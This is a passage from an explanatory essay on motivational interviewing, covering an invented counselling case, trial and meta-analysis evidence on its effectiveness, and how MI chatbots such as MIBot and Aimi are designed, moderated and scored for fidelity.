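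A counsellor who gives in to the righting reflex would say, "But you owe four thousand pounds, and your daughter starts college next year." Both facts came from Nadia, but the counsellor is using them against her. She replies, "I've never missed a payment," and begins to defend the debt. A better reply is "It feels like a reward for getting through the day, and you managed three days without it." Nadia says, "They weren't bad days, actually. I went to bed earlier." She has begun to describe a benefit of changing, and the counsellor can ask her for more.

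Later the counsellor gets impatient and asks Nadia twice in a row whether she will delete the card details again tonight. Nadia shifts the subject to the counsellor, saying, "You've obviously never been in debt. You just want me to say yes so you can tick a box."

The counsellor apologises and lets Nadia choose the new focus: "I'm sorry. I asked you that twice, and it sounded as if I'd already decided for you. What would be more useful to talk about?" After a pause, Nadia says that the evenings have been very quiet since her daughter started going out more. The card details can wait, and Nadia may decide not to come back to them. A poor reply would be "I'm only trying to help, and you did say you wanted to save", because it defends the counsellor and treats Nadia's earlier words as a promise she has broken. Another ruler question would do no better, because it would press on with the task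 she has just objected to.

### Experiments on confrontation

Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, tested whether therapists provoke their clients' resistance. They first coded videotapes of therapy sessions and found that clients were more likely to respond uncooperatively after a therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to after the therapist supported them or encouraged them to talk. Difficult clients might lead therapists to teach and confront more, so Patterson and Forgatch then ran an experiment. Therapists worked normally, then deliberately taught and confronted, then stopped, then started again. Noncompliance rose in the teaching and confronting phases. Miller and Rose describe it as rising and falling in steps with the therapist's style.

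As in Glynn and Moyers's study, each client experienced both styles, and the repeated switching between them makes gradual drift an unlikely explanation for the result. But single-subject experiments like this usually involve only a few people, and this one measured cooperation during sessions, not whether clients' lives changed afterwards. Patterson and Forgatch called the finding a paradox for the behaviour modifier, because teaching is much of a behaviour therapist's job.

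The 1993 trial by Miller and colleagues measured how much its 18 women and 24 men drank after a two-session check-up. Some had the check-up immediately, with either confrontational or client-centred counselling, and the rest had it after a wait. Overall, drinking fell by 57 per cent within six weeks and was still down a year later. Clients who were confronted resisted more, and those who resisted more tended to drink more later. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more the client tended to be drinking at one year (r = 0.65).

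Advocates of MI often quote that correlation, but while the trial is good evidence that confrontation makes clients argue back, it is much weaker evidence that it makes them drink more. The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. If confrontation causes resistance and resistance causes drinking, the confronted group should have drunk more. The trial may have been too small to show this, since with about 14 people in each group it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is very large for two counselling sessions. The small sample also makes the correlation imprecise. If it came from the 28 or so people counselled immediately, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.37 and 0.82. Confrontation was also the only coded counsellor behaviour that predicted drinking, and counsellors may have confronted hardest the clients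 who were least willing to change.

Later work mostly supports the view that arguing tends to increase resistance. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* reports that the larger of Magill's two meta-analyses linked advising, confronting and directing to more sustain talk, but found no link to change talk. Westra and Aviram cite a review by Beutler and colleagues which concluded that directive therapists reliably meet more resistance. They also found that anxious clients who had MI before cognitive behavioural therapy showed much less resistance during the therapy than clients who had the therapy without MI first, and that this reduction statistically accounted for their better results.

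In *Empirical studies of noncompliance to behavioral therapy*, Reynolds (1998) observed six mothers, each over six sessions of parent training, and found that they were more likely to be uncooperative immediately after the therapist was supportive than after the therapist was directive. Yet mothers whose therapists were more supportive overall cooperated more. One possible reason is that clients who feel safe also voice their objections. A sample of six is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to judge a counsellor's reply by the client's next sentence.

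It is still uncertain how much clients' behaviour changes when they argue less. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* found that, in a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, talk against change predicted later drinking more consistently than change talk did. This matches the meta-analyses, but all of these findings are correlations. Researchers have since also tried confrontation by chatbot, which makes it easier to vary only the style.

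### When the person decides against changing

If Nadia comes to a third session and says, "I've thought about it properly. I can pay the debt off slowly, I like my evenings as they are, and I'm going to carry on," all of this is sustain talk by definition. A counsellor trained to hear sustain talk as one side of ambivalence may respond with an amplified reflection and wait for the other side to appear. But the definition doesn't distinguish a considered refusal from a passing doubt, so the counsellor has to look at other things, such as whether Nadia can describe the case for changing without being prompted and whether she still holds the same view a week later. It also helps to know whether she is refusing the change or the counsellor, because an apology might resolve the second kind of refusal but should make no difference to the first.

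If the decision stands, the counsellor is supposed to stop steering. SAMHSA's principle is that "It is not a change goal until the client says so." Miller and Rollnick argue that, short of measures such as imprisonment, nobody can take a client's choice away, so a counsellor who stops trying to make people change is only giving up "a power that you never had". Counsellors can't force clients to change, but they do have influence, and MI is designed to use it. Knowing that Nadia will decide for herself in the end doesn't help the counsellor judge when to stop influencing her. Elsewhere, Miller and Rollnick give a better reason to stop, which is that MI is not for getting people to do what the helper wants and the client's interests come first.

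A counsellor who accepts Nadia's decision can still think the debt is dangerous and can ask whether she would like to hear why. If she says no, the counsellor drops the subject.

Acceptance also works as a technique. Miller and Rollnick write that people who feel accepted as they are become able to change, and SAMHSA recommends emphasising choice partly because it opens up the possibility that the client will choose to change. A counsellor could therefore say "It's up to you" entirely for its effect, and Nadia could tell whether the counsellor meant it only from what happened next. If it was a tactic, the counsellor would keep the target behaviour and bring out the ruler again the following week. A counsellor who had accepted her refusal would drop the target, sum up her decision and her reasons without weakening them or saving the debt for last, and ask whether she wanted help with anything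 else.

"Coming alongside" is a borderline case. The glossary from the Center for Care Innovations defines it as accepting and reflecting the client's theme when sustain talk or discord persists. The counsellor might tell Nadia, "Perhaps the shopping is worth the debt to you." If she answers, "Yes, it is," a counsellor who meant the remark sincerely has nothing more to ask about the shopping.

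## How well the method works when people deliver it

Nadia is invented, so her progress doesn't show how often counsellors succeed. Trials are better evidence, but their results depend heavily on what the comparison group received. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz, Burke and colleagues, 2010) pooled 119 studies of MI for drinking, smoking, drug use, gambling, diet, exercise and other behaviours. It expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

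MI had an average effect of 0.28 when compared with weak alternatives, such as a waiting list, a leaflet or unspecified usual care. The average effect was 0.09 when MI was compared with another specific treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or a 12-step programme, and the data were compatible with anything from −0.01 to 0.18. An effect of 0.28 means that about 61 of every 100 people who had MI would do better than the average person in the comparison group, and an effect of 0.09 means that about 54 would. The number would be 50 if MI did nothing. Results varied a lot, and a quarter of the comparisons showed no benefit or favoured the other group.

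Doing about as well as other treatments is a respectable result, especially if MI takes less time. MI averaged 207 minutes and the other treatments 308, though that difference could be due to chance. Saving time matters less with a chatbot, because running it for longer costs almost nothing.

| Outcome | Effect against weak comparisons (number of comparisons) | Effect against specific treatments (number of comparisons) |
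|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.39 (3) | Not tested |
| Smoking | 0.35 (18) | −0.21 (5) |
| Taking part in treatment | 0.35 (20) | 0.12 (14) |
| Cannabis | 0.30 (14) | 0.07 (3) |
| Alcohol | 0.20 (47) | 0.03 (21) |
| Diet, exercise and other healthy habits | 0.19 (7) | 0.30 (4) |
| Other drugs | 0.16 (10) | −0.12 (7) |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column are. MI looks strongest for gambling and weakest for drugs such as cocaine and heroin, but the differences between behaviours could be due to chance, and the gambling figure comes from only three comparisons. Lundahl and colleagues used only studies from peer-reviewed journals, which tend to publish successes, so the true effects may be smaller.

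### Drinking and drugs

In 2023, Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* The update covers 93 trials with 22,776 people. The table gives its effect sizes, with an asterisk where the data are compatible with no effect.

| Comparison group | Right after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
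|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

In Cochrane's analysis, MI starts with a moderate effect of 0.48 compared with no intervention, which later shrinks to a quarter of that size. Lundahl and colleagues found no such fading, with an average effect of 0.15 immediately after treatment and 0.29 between four and twelve months. Both analyses include different trials at each time point, so neither shows how the effect changes in the same people. I would put little weight on Cochrane's 0.48 because it comes from just six trials with 471 people.

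The third row is the most encouraging. Its comparison group had their drinking or drug use assessed and received the results but no counselling, so the difference comes closer than the others to isolating what the conversation adds. It is also the only row with evidence the reviewers rated as moderately certain. They rated the rest low or very low, and judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias. The benefit appeared only at the later follow-ups, so the eight-week dismantling trial by Morgenstern and colleagues might have been too short to detect it.

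In five trials with 1,495 people, MI made no difference to readiness to change compared with no intervention, even though its purpose is to strengthen motivation. The certainty of this evidence is very low, and Lundahl and colleagues found a small effect on people's intention to change, so it is still unclear whether MI increases motivation.

Cochrane's *Motivational interviewing (MI) for preventing alcohol misuse in young adults* (2016) pooled 84 trials with 22,872 people, most of whom had a single session. Four months or more later, MI had cut their drinking from 13.7 drinks a week to 12.5, but had not affected binge drinking or drink-driving. The reviewers concluded that effects of this size were too small to matter for policy or practice, and warned that flaws in the trials may have inflated them. Their conclusion is reasonable for an hour of a counsellor's time, but if the effect is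 real, it is less obviously right for a program that could hold the same conversation with a very large number of students at little cost.

### Extra quitters per hundred

Results for smoking are easier to picture because the outcome is whether people quit. *Motivational interviewing for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Thompson and colleagues, 2019), another Cochrane review, covers 37 trials with over 15,000 smokers and at least six months of follow-up.

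| Comparison | Trials | Quitters per 100 in the comparison group | Quitters per 100 with MI (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI against no treatment | 4 | 22 | 19 (14 to 25) |
| MI added to other help, against that help alone | 12 | 15 | 16 (13 to 20) |
| MI against other help | 19 | 9 | 11 (8 to 15) |
| More intensive MI against less intensive MI | 5 | 17 | 21 (19 to 23) |

MI produced about two more quitters per hundred people than other kinds of help, usually something briefer such as a few minutes' advice or a booklet. The true figure could be anywhere from one fewer to six more. Only the advantage of more intensive MI is clearly above zero, and it disappears when Lindson and colleagues exclude three trials at high risk of bias. They rated all four results as low certainty.

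This is much less impressive than the 0.35 for smoking in the earlier meta-analysis, which also counted shorter follow-ups. The 2015 version of the Cochrane review also found a modest benefit. For the 2019 version, Lindson and colleagues removed trials in which the MI group received something besides MI that the comparison group did not. They think those extras may have accounted for part of the earlier benefit.

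MI may even be the wrong choice for someone who has already decided to change. Only one trial, though a fairly large one with 755 people, compared it with other help among smokers who all wanted to quit. About half as many people quit with MI as with health education, which gave them information and helped them plan for the situations that made them smoke. A smoker who has already decided probably gains little from being asked why she rated importance at 6, so a chatbot should find out whether a user has decided before it starts evoking reasons to change. The three trials that recruited smokers with no wish to quit, for whom MI might be expected to work better, were too imprecise to show either benefit or harm.

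*Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) covers 104 reviews from across the field. Of the 155 pooled comparisons in those reviews, 128 had low or very low-quality evidence. Eleven had moderate-quality evidence of a benefit, mostly small and lasting less than six months. The benefits included less drinking, less drug use among people with an addiction, and more physical activity. The paper also reports moderate-quality evidence of a small benefit for smoking over no treatment, but it predates the 2019 Cochrane review and includes that review's more favourable 2015 version.

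### Nurses sending instant messages

Most of this counselling was face to face or by telephone, whereas many chatbots use text. *Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It reports a trial in Hong Kong in which nurses conducted brief MI through WhatsApp or WeChat with 728 smokers who had conditions such as heart disease and diabetes. The participants had smoked for more than 30 years on average, and none intended to quit within six months.

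Each participant first chose a habit other than smoking to work on (diet, exercise, sleep or drinking) and discussed it with a nurse in person for ten minutes. For the next six months, the nurse sent messages twice a week to start a conversation. The early messages supported the person's chosen change, and later ones encouraged them to think about quitting smoking as well. Ho and colleagues call this the foot-in-the-door technique, because people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. It is hard to reconcile with SAMHSA's principle that something is not a change goal until the client says so. The comparison group received ten minutes of health advice and a self-help booklet.

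After a year, breath and saliva tests confirmed that 15 of the 364 people in the messaging group had quit smoking (4.1 per cent), against 5 of 364 in the comparison group (1.4 per cent). That is three times the rate, or one extra quitter for every 36 people the nurses messaged, but the difference is only ten people. Counting everyone who said they had quit, there were 36 in the messaging group and 27 in the other, a gap that could easily be chance. Only 26 of these 63 people came in for the tests, and the researchers counted the rest as still smoking, so a few more people attending could have changed the conclusion.

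Among people who hadn't quit, the messages had a clearer effect on motivation while they were being sent. At three months, 31 per cent of the messaging group intended to quit, against 19 per cent of the comparison group. At six months, 29 per cent reported trying to quit, against 14 per cent. Six months after the messages stopped, neither difference was statistically significant.

About half of the messaging group had at least three conversations with a nurse, and 7 per cent of these people quit, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. This difference can't all be attributed to the conversations, because people who are becoming more willing to quit are also more likely to answer messages. The main result can't all be attributed to MI either, since the messaging group had six months of a nurse's attention and the other group had ten minutes.

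Even so, chatbot developers could realistically aim for the trial's result of two or three extra confirmed quitters per hundred among people who had no plans to quit. The nurses had the benefit of an in-person meeting, which a chatbot would lack, but they replied only between 9 am and 7 pm, while a chatbot could reply at any hour. Ho and colleagues argue that smokers this ambivalent need a professional's judgement and that AI should only assist, but their trial did not test that view because it had no chatbot group.

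### The fidelity puzzle

A chatbot can follow the rules of MI more consistently than most counsellors, but trials of human counsellors give little reason to expect better results from doing so. In trials against specific treatments, Lundahl and colleagues found an average effect of 0.00 when counsellors followed a manual and 0.45 when they didn't, confirming the pattern in an earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies. In the smoking review, MI did no better than other help in trials that monitored fidelity (a ratio of quit rates of 0.98), while in trials that didn't, people who had MI were 1.83 times as likely to quit.

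Bad counselling does not explain this. Eight of the monitored smoking trials reported fidelity results. Seven met their own standards, and the eighth narrowly missed.

Against weak comparisons, Lundahl and colleagues found that using a manual made hardly any difference. Plain MI had an effect of 0.17 with a manual and 0.24 without, and MI with feedback had 0.32 and 0.34. This counts against Miller and Rose's explanation for the failure of the drug trial for which Miller wrote the manual, which is roughly that manuals may make good counsellors rigid. If a manual made the counselling worse, it should do so whatever the comparison group receives. The trial's failure is also less surprising than it sounds, because it had just over 100 people in each group, and a trial of that size would miss a true effect of 0.2 about seven times in ten.

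The gap may instead reflect how researchers ran the trials. Among the trials that compared MI with another specific treatment, the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. A team that wrote a manual for MI may well have written one for the other treatment too, and so given it a fairer chance. Unmonitored counsellors can also add advice or practical help that isn't part of MI, and any benefit from it then looks like an effect of MI. In the smoking review, two trials with unusually large effects account for some of the advantage of unmonitored MI.

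A third possibility, which Forsberg and colleagues suspect, is that fidelity scores miss something important. Magill's correlations also suggest this. The share of MI-consistent remarks had a correlation of 0.11 with the share of change talk, and the balance of talk had a correlation of 0.16 with outcomes. If fidelity worked only through what clients say, its correlation with outcomes would be about 0.02, the product of the two. Fidelity may also work in other ways, but raising a chatbot's score on this measure would probably not improve outcomes much by changing what users say.

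Stricter trials seem to me the best of the three explanations, although all of this evidence comes from comparing one trial with another, and counsellors were not randomly assigned to work with or without a manual. If that explanation is right, a chatbot with excellent fidelity should do about as well as closely monitored counsellors, which for smoking means no better than other help. Fidelity is more useful as a minimum standard, since a low score can reveal that a chatbot confronts people or gives advice they didn't ask for. A randomized test would be much easier with software, because developers can randomly assign users to a strict or a loose version of the same program and see which group changes more.

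## How a chatbot is made to conduct the interview

The simplest MI chatbot is rule-based and follows a branching script, choosing each line according to what the user clicks or types. Developers can check every line against the method before users see it and remove any that are confrontational. But the chatbot can only reflect statements that the developers anticipated. A second design keeps the scripted questions and has a language model write the reflections, which depend most on what the user has just said. In a fully generative design, the model writes everything.

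*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the University of Toronto and the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health tried all three designs while developing a chatbot for smokers. Their first version, from 2018 to 2020, used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to choose replies from fixed scripts. In 2022 they built a version that asked five scripted questions and answered each reply with "Thank you", to measure what reflections add. Later versions that year generated a reflection after each answer, and the last also had follow-up questions and branches. The fully generative version, MIBot v6.3A, followed in November 2024.

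Generated replies can respond to anything a user types, but nobody can check them all in advance. Developers therefore have to rely on written instructions to the model, called prompts, and on automatic checks during the conversation. The Toronto team put nearly all its instructions into one long prompt, while the developers of Aimi, a newer chatbot, divided them among several short ones.

### MIBot: one prompt and three observers

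MIBot's first prompt was only a few sentences long. It told GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, that it was a skilled MI counsellor whose job was to help smokers resolve their ambivalence, and that it should greet the next client by name. Beyond that, the model had to rely on what it had learned about MI in training.

The team tested each version of the prompt on researchers posing as smokers and on a second copy of GPT-4o playing a smoker. One simulated smoker worked 60 hours a week, had missed a promotion, and saw smoking as the only thing he had to look forward to. Engineers and MI clinicians then read the transcripts together and revised the prompt to fix the faults they found.

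| Fault | Instruction the team added |
|---|---|
| Long replies that could overwhelm the user | Keep replies short and don't talk more than the client |
| Difficult vocabulary | Use simple language suited to the client |
| Assumptions about how much the person smoked | "You don't know anything about the client's nicotine use yet" |
| Rushed rapport, with smoking raised almost at once | Begin with friendly conversation and lead up to smoking gradually |
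| Planning too early | Wait for signs of readiness, summarise, and ask permission before planning |

Planning too early is the mistake Miller and Rose suspected in the drug trial where clients' commitment collapsed. MIBot's prompt lists signs that a smoker may be ready, such as more change talk, less sustain talk and questions about how to quit. If the smoker becomes defensive or hesitant, the prompt tells the model to go back to evoking or to rebuild the relationship. But the program has no separate mechanism that measures readiness or blocks a premature question about plans, so it depends on the model to detect the signs and act on them.

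Three more copies of GPT-4o, which the team calls observers, follow the conversation with prompts of their own.

- The **moderator** checks each reply for encouragement to self-harm or to carry on smoking. If it flags one, the program generates another, up to five times. The team made the moderator oversensitive on purpose, since a false alarm costs only a new draft. In their study, the program always had an acceptable reply within four attempts.
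- The **off-track classifier** looks for users who are deliberately leading the conversation somewhere else. It gives them the benefit of the doubt, and its prompt specifies that disagreeing with the counsellor doesn't count.
- The **end classifier** judges whether either side wants to stop. If so, the chatbot summarises the conversation and asks whether the user would like to continue.

The moderator may also block something that a human counsellor would say. The developers prompted it to flag replies that validate the smoker's current behaviour and encourage it, but to let neutral reflections through. A counsellor who is "coming alongside" might tell a smoker that perhaps the cigarettes are worth the risk to him. The moderator could easily flag that remark, so a smoker who has thought it over and decided to keep smoking is unlikely to hear MIBot accept his decision in those terms. Users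 can't change this limit.

### Aimi: a chain of short prompts

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Aimi, a chatbot developed by researchers in Singapore, Zurich and Edinburgh. They avoided a single long prompt because language models tend to follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. A separate document specifies the target behaviour, the intended users and any guidelines, so developers can switch Aimi from exercise to diet without rewriting the rest of the system.

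Each message from the user sets off three steps:

1. **Find the stage.** The conversation starts at engaging. A prompt asks the model whether the conversation has met the goals of the current task, and if it has, the program moves on to focusing, evoking or planning. Other prompts check whether the user has gone off topic or, during planning, has changed their mind about the goal.
2. **Plan the reply.** The model receives the conversation so far, the document about the target behaviour, and a list of techniques that suit the current stage. From these it drafts a plan for its response.
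3. **Write the reply.** A final prompt turns the plan into the message that the user sees.

Suppose a user has been planning a daily walk but then writes that she hates walking and would rather swim. The program detects the new goal and returns from the planning stage to the evoking stage. The model might then outline a reply that reflects her dislike of walking and asks what appeals to her about swimming, and then write it.

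This design controls the order of the conversation more firmly than MIBot's does, because the model doesn't receive the planning techniques until the program has reached the planning stage. It is also less flexible. Shenoi and colleagues describe only one step backwards, from planning to evoking, whereas a human counsellor who had annoyed a client would return to engaging at any point. The off-topic check could also steer users away from relevant subjects. In Shenoi and colleagues' example, a user brings up stress at work in a session about exercise, and Aimi would acknowledge it before returning to exercise. Yet stress at work may be the reason the user doesn't exercise, and a good counsellor would probably ask about it.

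Aimi runs on Llama 3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The team chose a medium-sized model partly for speed, and half of Aimi's replies took less than five seconds.

Developers can also train a model further instead of relying on prompts. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, trained three small Chinese-language models on 2,000 counselling dialogues that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of MI. When two researchers played clients, the models came close to real counsellors on overall ratings, but made fewer complex reflections and fewer reflections per question.

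### Three ways to score a transcript

To measure a chatbot's fidelity, coders divide a transcript into utterances, each expressing a single thought, and put each utterance in a category. They then calculate summary scores, of which these three are the most common:

- **MI-consistent share** = MI-consistent counsellor utterances ÷ all counsellor utterances that count for or against the method
- **Reflection-to-question ratio** = reflections ÷ questions
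- **Change talk share** = change talk ÷ (change talk + sustain talk)

Take an invented conversation between a chatbot and Owen, who smokes. The table groups what each of them wrote by category.

| Category | Utterances | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: reflection | "The cough is getting to you." "That break matters to you." "You want to keep up with your son." "Quitting for good feels a long way off." | 4 |
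| Chatbot: question | "What do you like about smoking?" "What worries you about it?" "Why is importance a 5 and not a 2?" "What would you like to do next?" | 4 |
| Chatbot: affirmation | "Those two weeks without a cigarette took determination." | 1 |
| Chatbot: advice without permission | "You should try nicotine patches." | 1 |
| Owen: change talk | "I cough every morning." "I want to be able to play football with my son." "OK, I'll try patches." | 3 |
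| Owen: sustain talk | "It's the only break I get at work." "I don't think I could quit for good." | 2 |
| Owen: neutral | "I'm on nights this week." | 1 |

Nine of the chatbot's ten utterances are consistent with MI, so its MI-consistent share is 90 per cent. It made four reflections and asked four questions, a reflection-to-question ratio of 1. By the usual standards for human counsellors, a ratio of 1 is fair and 2 is good. Owen's change talk share is 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60 per cent, since his neutral remark doesn't count.

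Ali and colleagues calculated the same scores for MIBot's conversations with 106 smokers. They compared these scores with those for a public collection of counselling videos, mostly demonstrations, that other researchers had sorted into good and bad examples.

| Average score | Bad examples | Good examples | MIBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent share | 48% | 92% | 98% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
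| Change talk share | 23% | 53% | 59% |

GPT-4o did the coding as well as the counselling. Its agreement with two expert clinicians, who coded ten of the transcripts, was between 0.58 and 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is respectable, but it still leaves plenty of disagreement about individual remarks. Ali and colleagues also counted every question as MI-consistent, whereas the standard formula counts only open ones. They think this made little difference because MIBot seldom asked closed questions.

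An MI-consistent share of 98 per cent mainly shows that MIBot rarely confronted smokers or gave them advice they hadn't asked for. A chatbot could score 100 per cent by asking only bland questions. The share of change talk is more informative about the user, but it depends on who the user is as well as on the chatbot's skill.

### The 106 smokers

Ali and colleagues recruited smokers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants rated themselves on the readiness ruler, chatted with MIBot by text for about 20 minutes, and rated themselves again immediately afterwards and a week later.

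| Average rating out of 10 | Before | Just after | A week later | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

The team chose confidence as the main outcome because earlier research found that, of the three ratings, it best predicted who quits. About 60 per cent of the smokers became more confident over the week, 28 per cent stayed the same, and the rest lost confidence. The other two ratings changed much less, so on average the smokers felt more able to quit but were little more convinced that they should do it now.

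The study had no control group, so some of the rise in confidence may be regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from day to day, and a group selected for low ratings will include some who were having a bad day. When they rate themselves again, the group's average tends to rise even without an intervention. Ali and colleagues started with 159 smokers and kept 106, including those with low confidence and some who were more confident but still met the team's criteria for needing MI. Most of the 53 they left out were presumably quite confident already.

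By a rough calculation, regression to the mean could explain between a quarter and a half of the 1.7-point rise. If the 53 excluded smokers had an average confidence of 7.5, the average for all 159 would be about 4.4, or 1.6 points above the average of those who stayed in. If ratings taken a week apart have a correlation of 0.7, the selected group's average should rise by 30 per cent of that gap, or about half a point, without any help. With a correlation of 0.5, it should rise by about 0.8 points.

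Confidence had already risen by 1.8 points at the end of the conversation, and a bad day doesn't usually pass in 20 minutes, so something about the session probably raised the ratings. It need not have been MI. The smokers knew what the chatbot was for, had just spent the session thinking about quitting, and were being paid. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given the answers they thought would get them paid. They planned a randomised trial against a simpler digital programme, which would deal with most of these problems.

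Participants also rated MIBot's empathy on a ten-question scale that patients use to rate doctors and nurses. It scored 42 out of 50, compared with 36 for the partly scripted version and 46 for nurses in an earlier study. Only 11 per cent of MIBot's users gave it full marks, compared with 48 per cent of the nurses' patients. MIBot scored lowest on making a plan of action with the user. The clinicians' efforts to stop it planning too early may have caused this, since many users had only one short conversation in which to reach a plan.

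### Comparisons with human counsellors

Shenoi and colleagues compared Aimi with a scripted chatbot and with a member of their research group who had recently trained in MI through a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. Eighteen adults had a text conversation about exercise with each of the three. The researchers asked everyone to pretend to be physically inactive, although 12 of the 18 already got the recommended amount of exercise. An MI expert then coded the transcripts.

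| Median score | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent share | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Share of reflections that were complex | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of questions that were open | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Change talk share | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Expert's overall rating out of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

The scripted chatbot also scored 100 per cent on the MI-consistent share in the first row, which confirms that a high score on this measure is easy to get. Aimi clearly beat the novice on open questions and change talk, but its lead on the two measures of reflection could be due to chance. The expert gave both an overall rating of 4, which means average competence. The study had only one coder and did not properly randomise the order of the conversations, so small differences are weak evidence. Role-players may also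 produce change talk more readily than people who dislike exercise, since they don't have to take the walk they agree to.

Participants' ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly, but their comments did. They found the novice warm but slow, typically taking 38 seconds to reply. The scripted chatbot was quick, and some people liked clicking on an answer. But one woman said the set answers made it feel as if the coach "was assuming how I felt". That is a serious fault in MI, because when users choose from a list, the developers have written the users' reasons for change as well as the chatbot's questions.

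Several people complained that Aimi kept repeating what they had said. Others wanted suggestions instead of questions. One man objected when Aimi asked how he thought walking would help his health, because he felt the coach should be telling him. His complaint is about MI itself, since Aimi was designed to draw out people's own views. More natural wording would not satisfy him, but he might be satisfied if Aimi asked permission and then gave him some information, which MI allows.

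*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) tested whether a model would reply as a therapist did. The researchers took 154 good sessions from the video collection that Ali and colleagues used. At each of the therapists' 3,706 turns, they gave GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, the conversation so far and had it write the next reply.

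The model's replies had little in common with the therapists' in wording and meaning, with an average similarity of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is identical. A second automatic measure, which uses a language model to rate how well a reply suits its context, averaged 0.72 out of 1. It is hard to tell how good 0.72 is, because the researchers didn't score any deliberately irrelevant replies for comparison. The two measures were unrelated, which makes sense if a conversation can continue well in many ways. The model's replies were much longer than the therapists', and both scores fell very slightly as sessions went on. Where the replies differed most, therapists were often clarifying a detail or ending the session, while the model's replies were still expressing empathy. Teferra and colleagues don't claim that the model is clinically equivalent to a therapist.

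*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach with ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and GPT-4.1. The models first replaced the therapist's lines in 96 written transcripts. An addiction psychiatrist had already rewritten those lines, with no time limit, to make them as faithful to MI as she could. All ten models reached at least a fair standard on the main ratings, and Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were competitive with the psychiatrist. The study then tested the three leading models on 34 real sessions from a clinic in Bengaluru, India. In rankings of the models and the psychiatrist who had conducted each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

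In the real sessions, about 96 per cent or more of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. The models also made at least 2.8 reflections for every question, against the psychiatrist's 1.2. But the psychiatrist's typical remark was 7 words long, while the models' ranged from 27 to 46. Jha and colleagues suggest that the models' advantage may partly come from the scoring system, which always gives credit for a complex reflection but gives none for a well-timed "yeah", even though that can be the best thing to say.

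One patient in the study recalled his father drinking undiluted alcohol in the morning. The psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?" Gemini 2.5 Pro instead wrote that seeing this had drawn a clear line for him about drinking. The model's reply is better MI on paper, but nobody can know which reply would have helped the patient more, because his next remark answered the psychiatrist. The models never had to handle a patient's reaction to their own replies, since each new reply built on a conversation that the psychiatrist had kept going.

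The replies did at least pass for human. Two other psychiatrists read the 96 written transcripts in three versions, one with the human therapist's lines and two with a model's. They identified the source correctly only 56 per cent of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the transcripts involved AI, so they would have been right more often if they had answered "AI" every time.

### Agreement that may not mean much

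Change talk that has little to do with the user's own motivation can also raise a chatbot's fidelity score. Owen may have written "OK, I'll try patches" because he was convinced, or because he wanted the chatbot to stop. Coders would count the remark as change talk either way. Without it, his change talk share would fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

In *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, Zeng and Nakano (2025) had 192 people recruited online talk to different chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. One chatbot had sample motivational interviewing dialogues in its prompt. Another kept a structured record of the user's goals, problems, experiences and plans, and used it to choose what to ask or reflect back next.

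With the first chatbot, about 80 per cent of users' change talk came in response to advice. With the structured one, 1 to 3 per cent did, close to the roughly 1 per cent in professional sessions. Users of both chatbots made only about two to four change talk remarks per conversation, whereas the professionals' clients made more than 20. Part of that gap arises because people say more when speaking than when typing.

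Users nevertheless reported feeling more motivated after talking to the chatbot that gave advice. Zeng and Nakano interpret this as over-reliance on AI, and argue that people tend to dislike systems that make them think for themselves. The users may also have wanted practical advice and benefited from it. The study didn't track what they did afterwards, so it can't show which explanation is right. In Aimi's trial, the participants who complained also wanted more advice. Developers who tune a chatbot to please its users may therefore move it away from MI.

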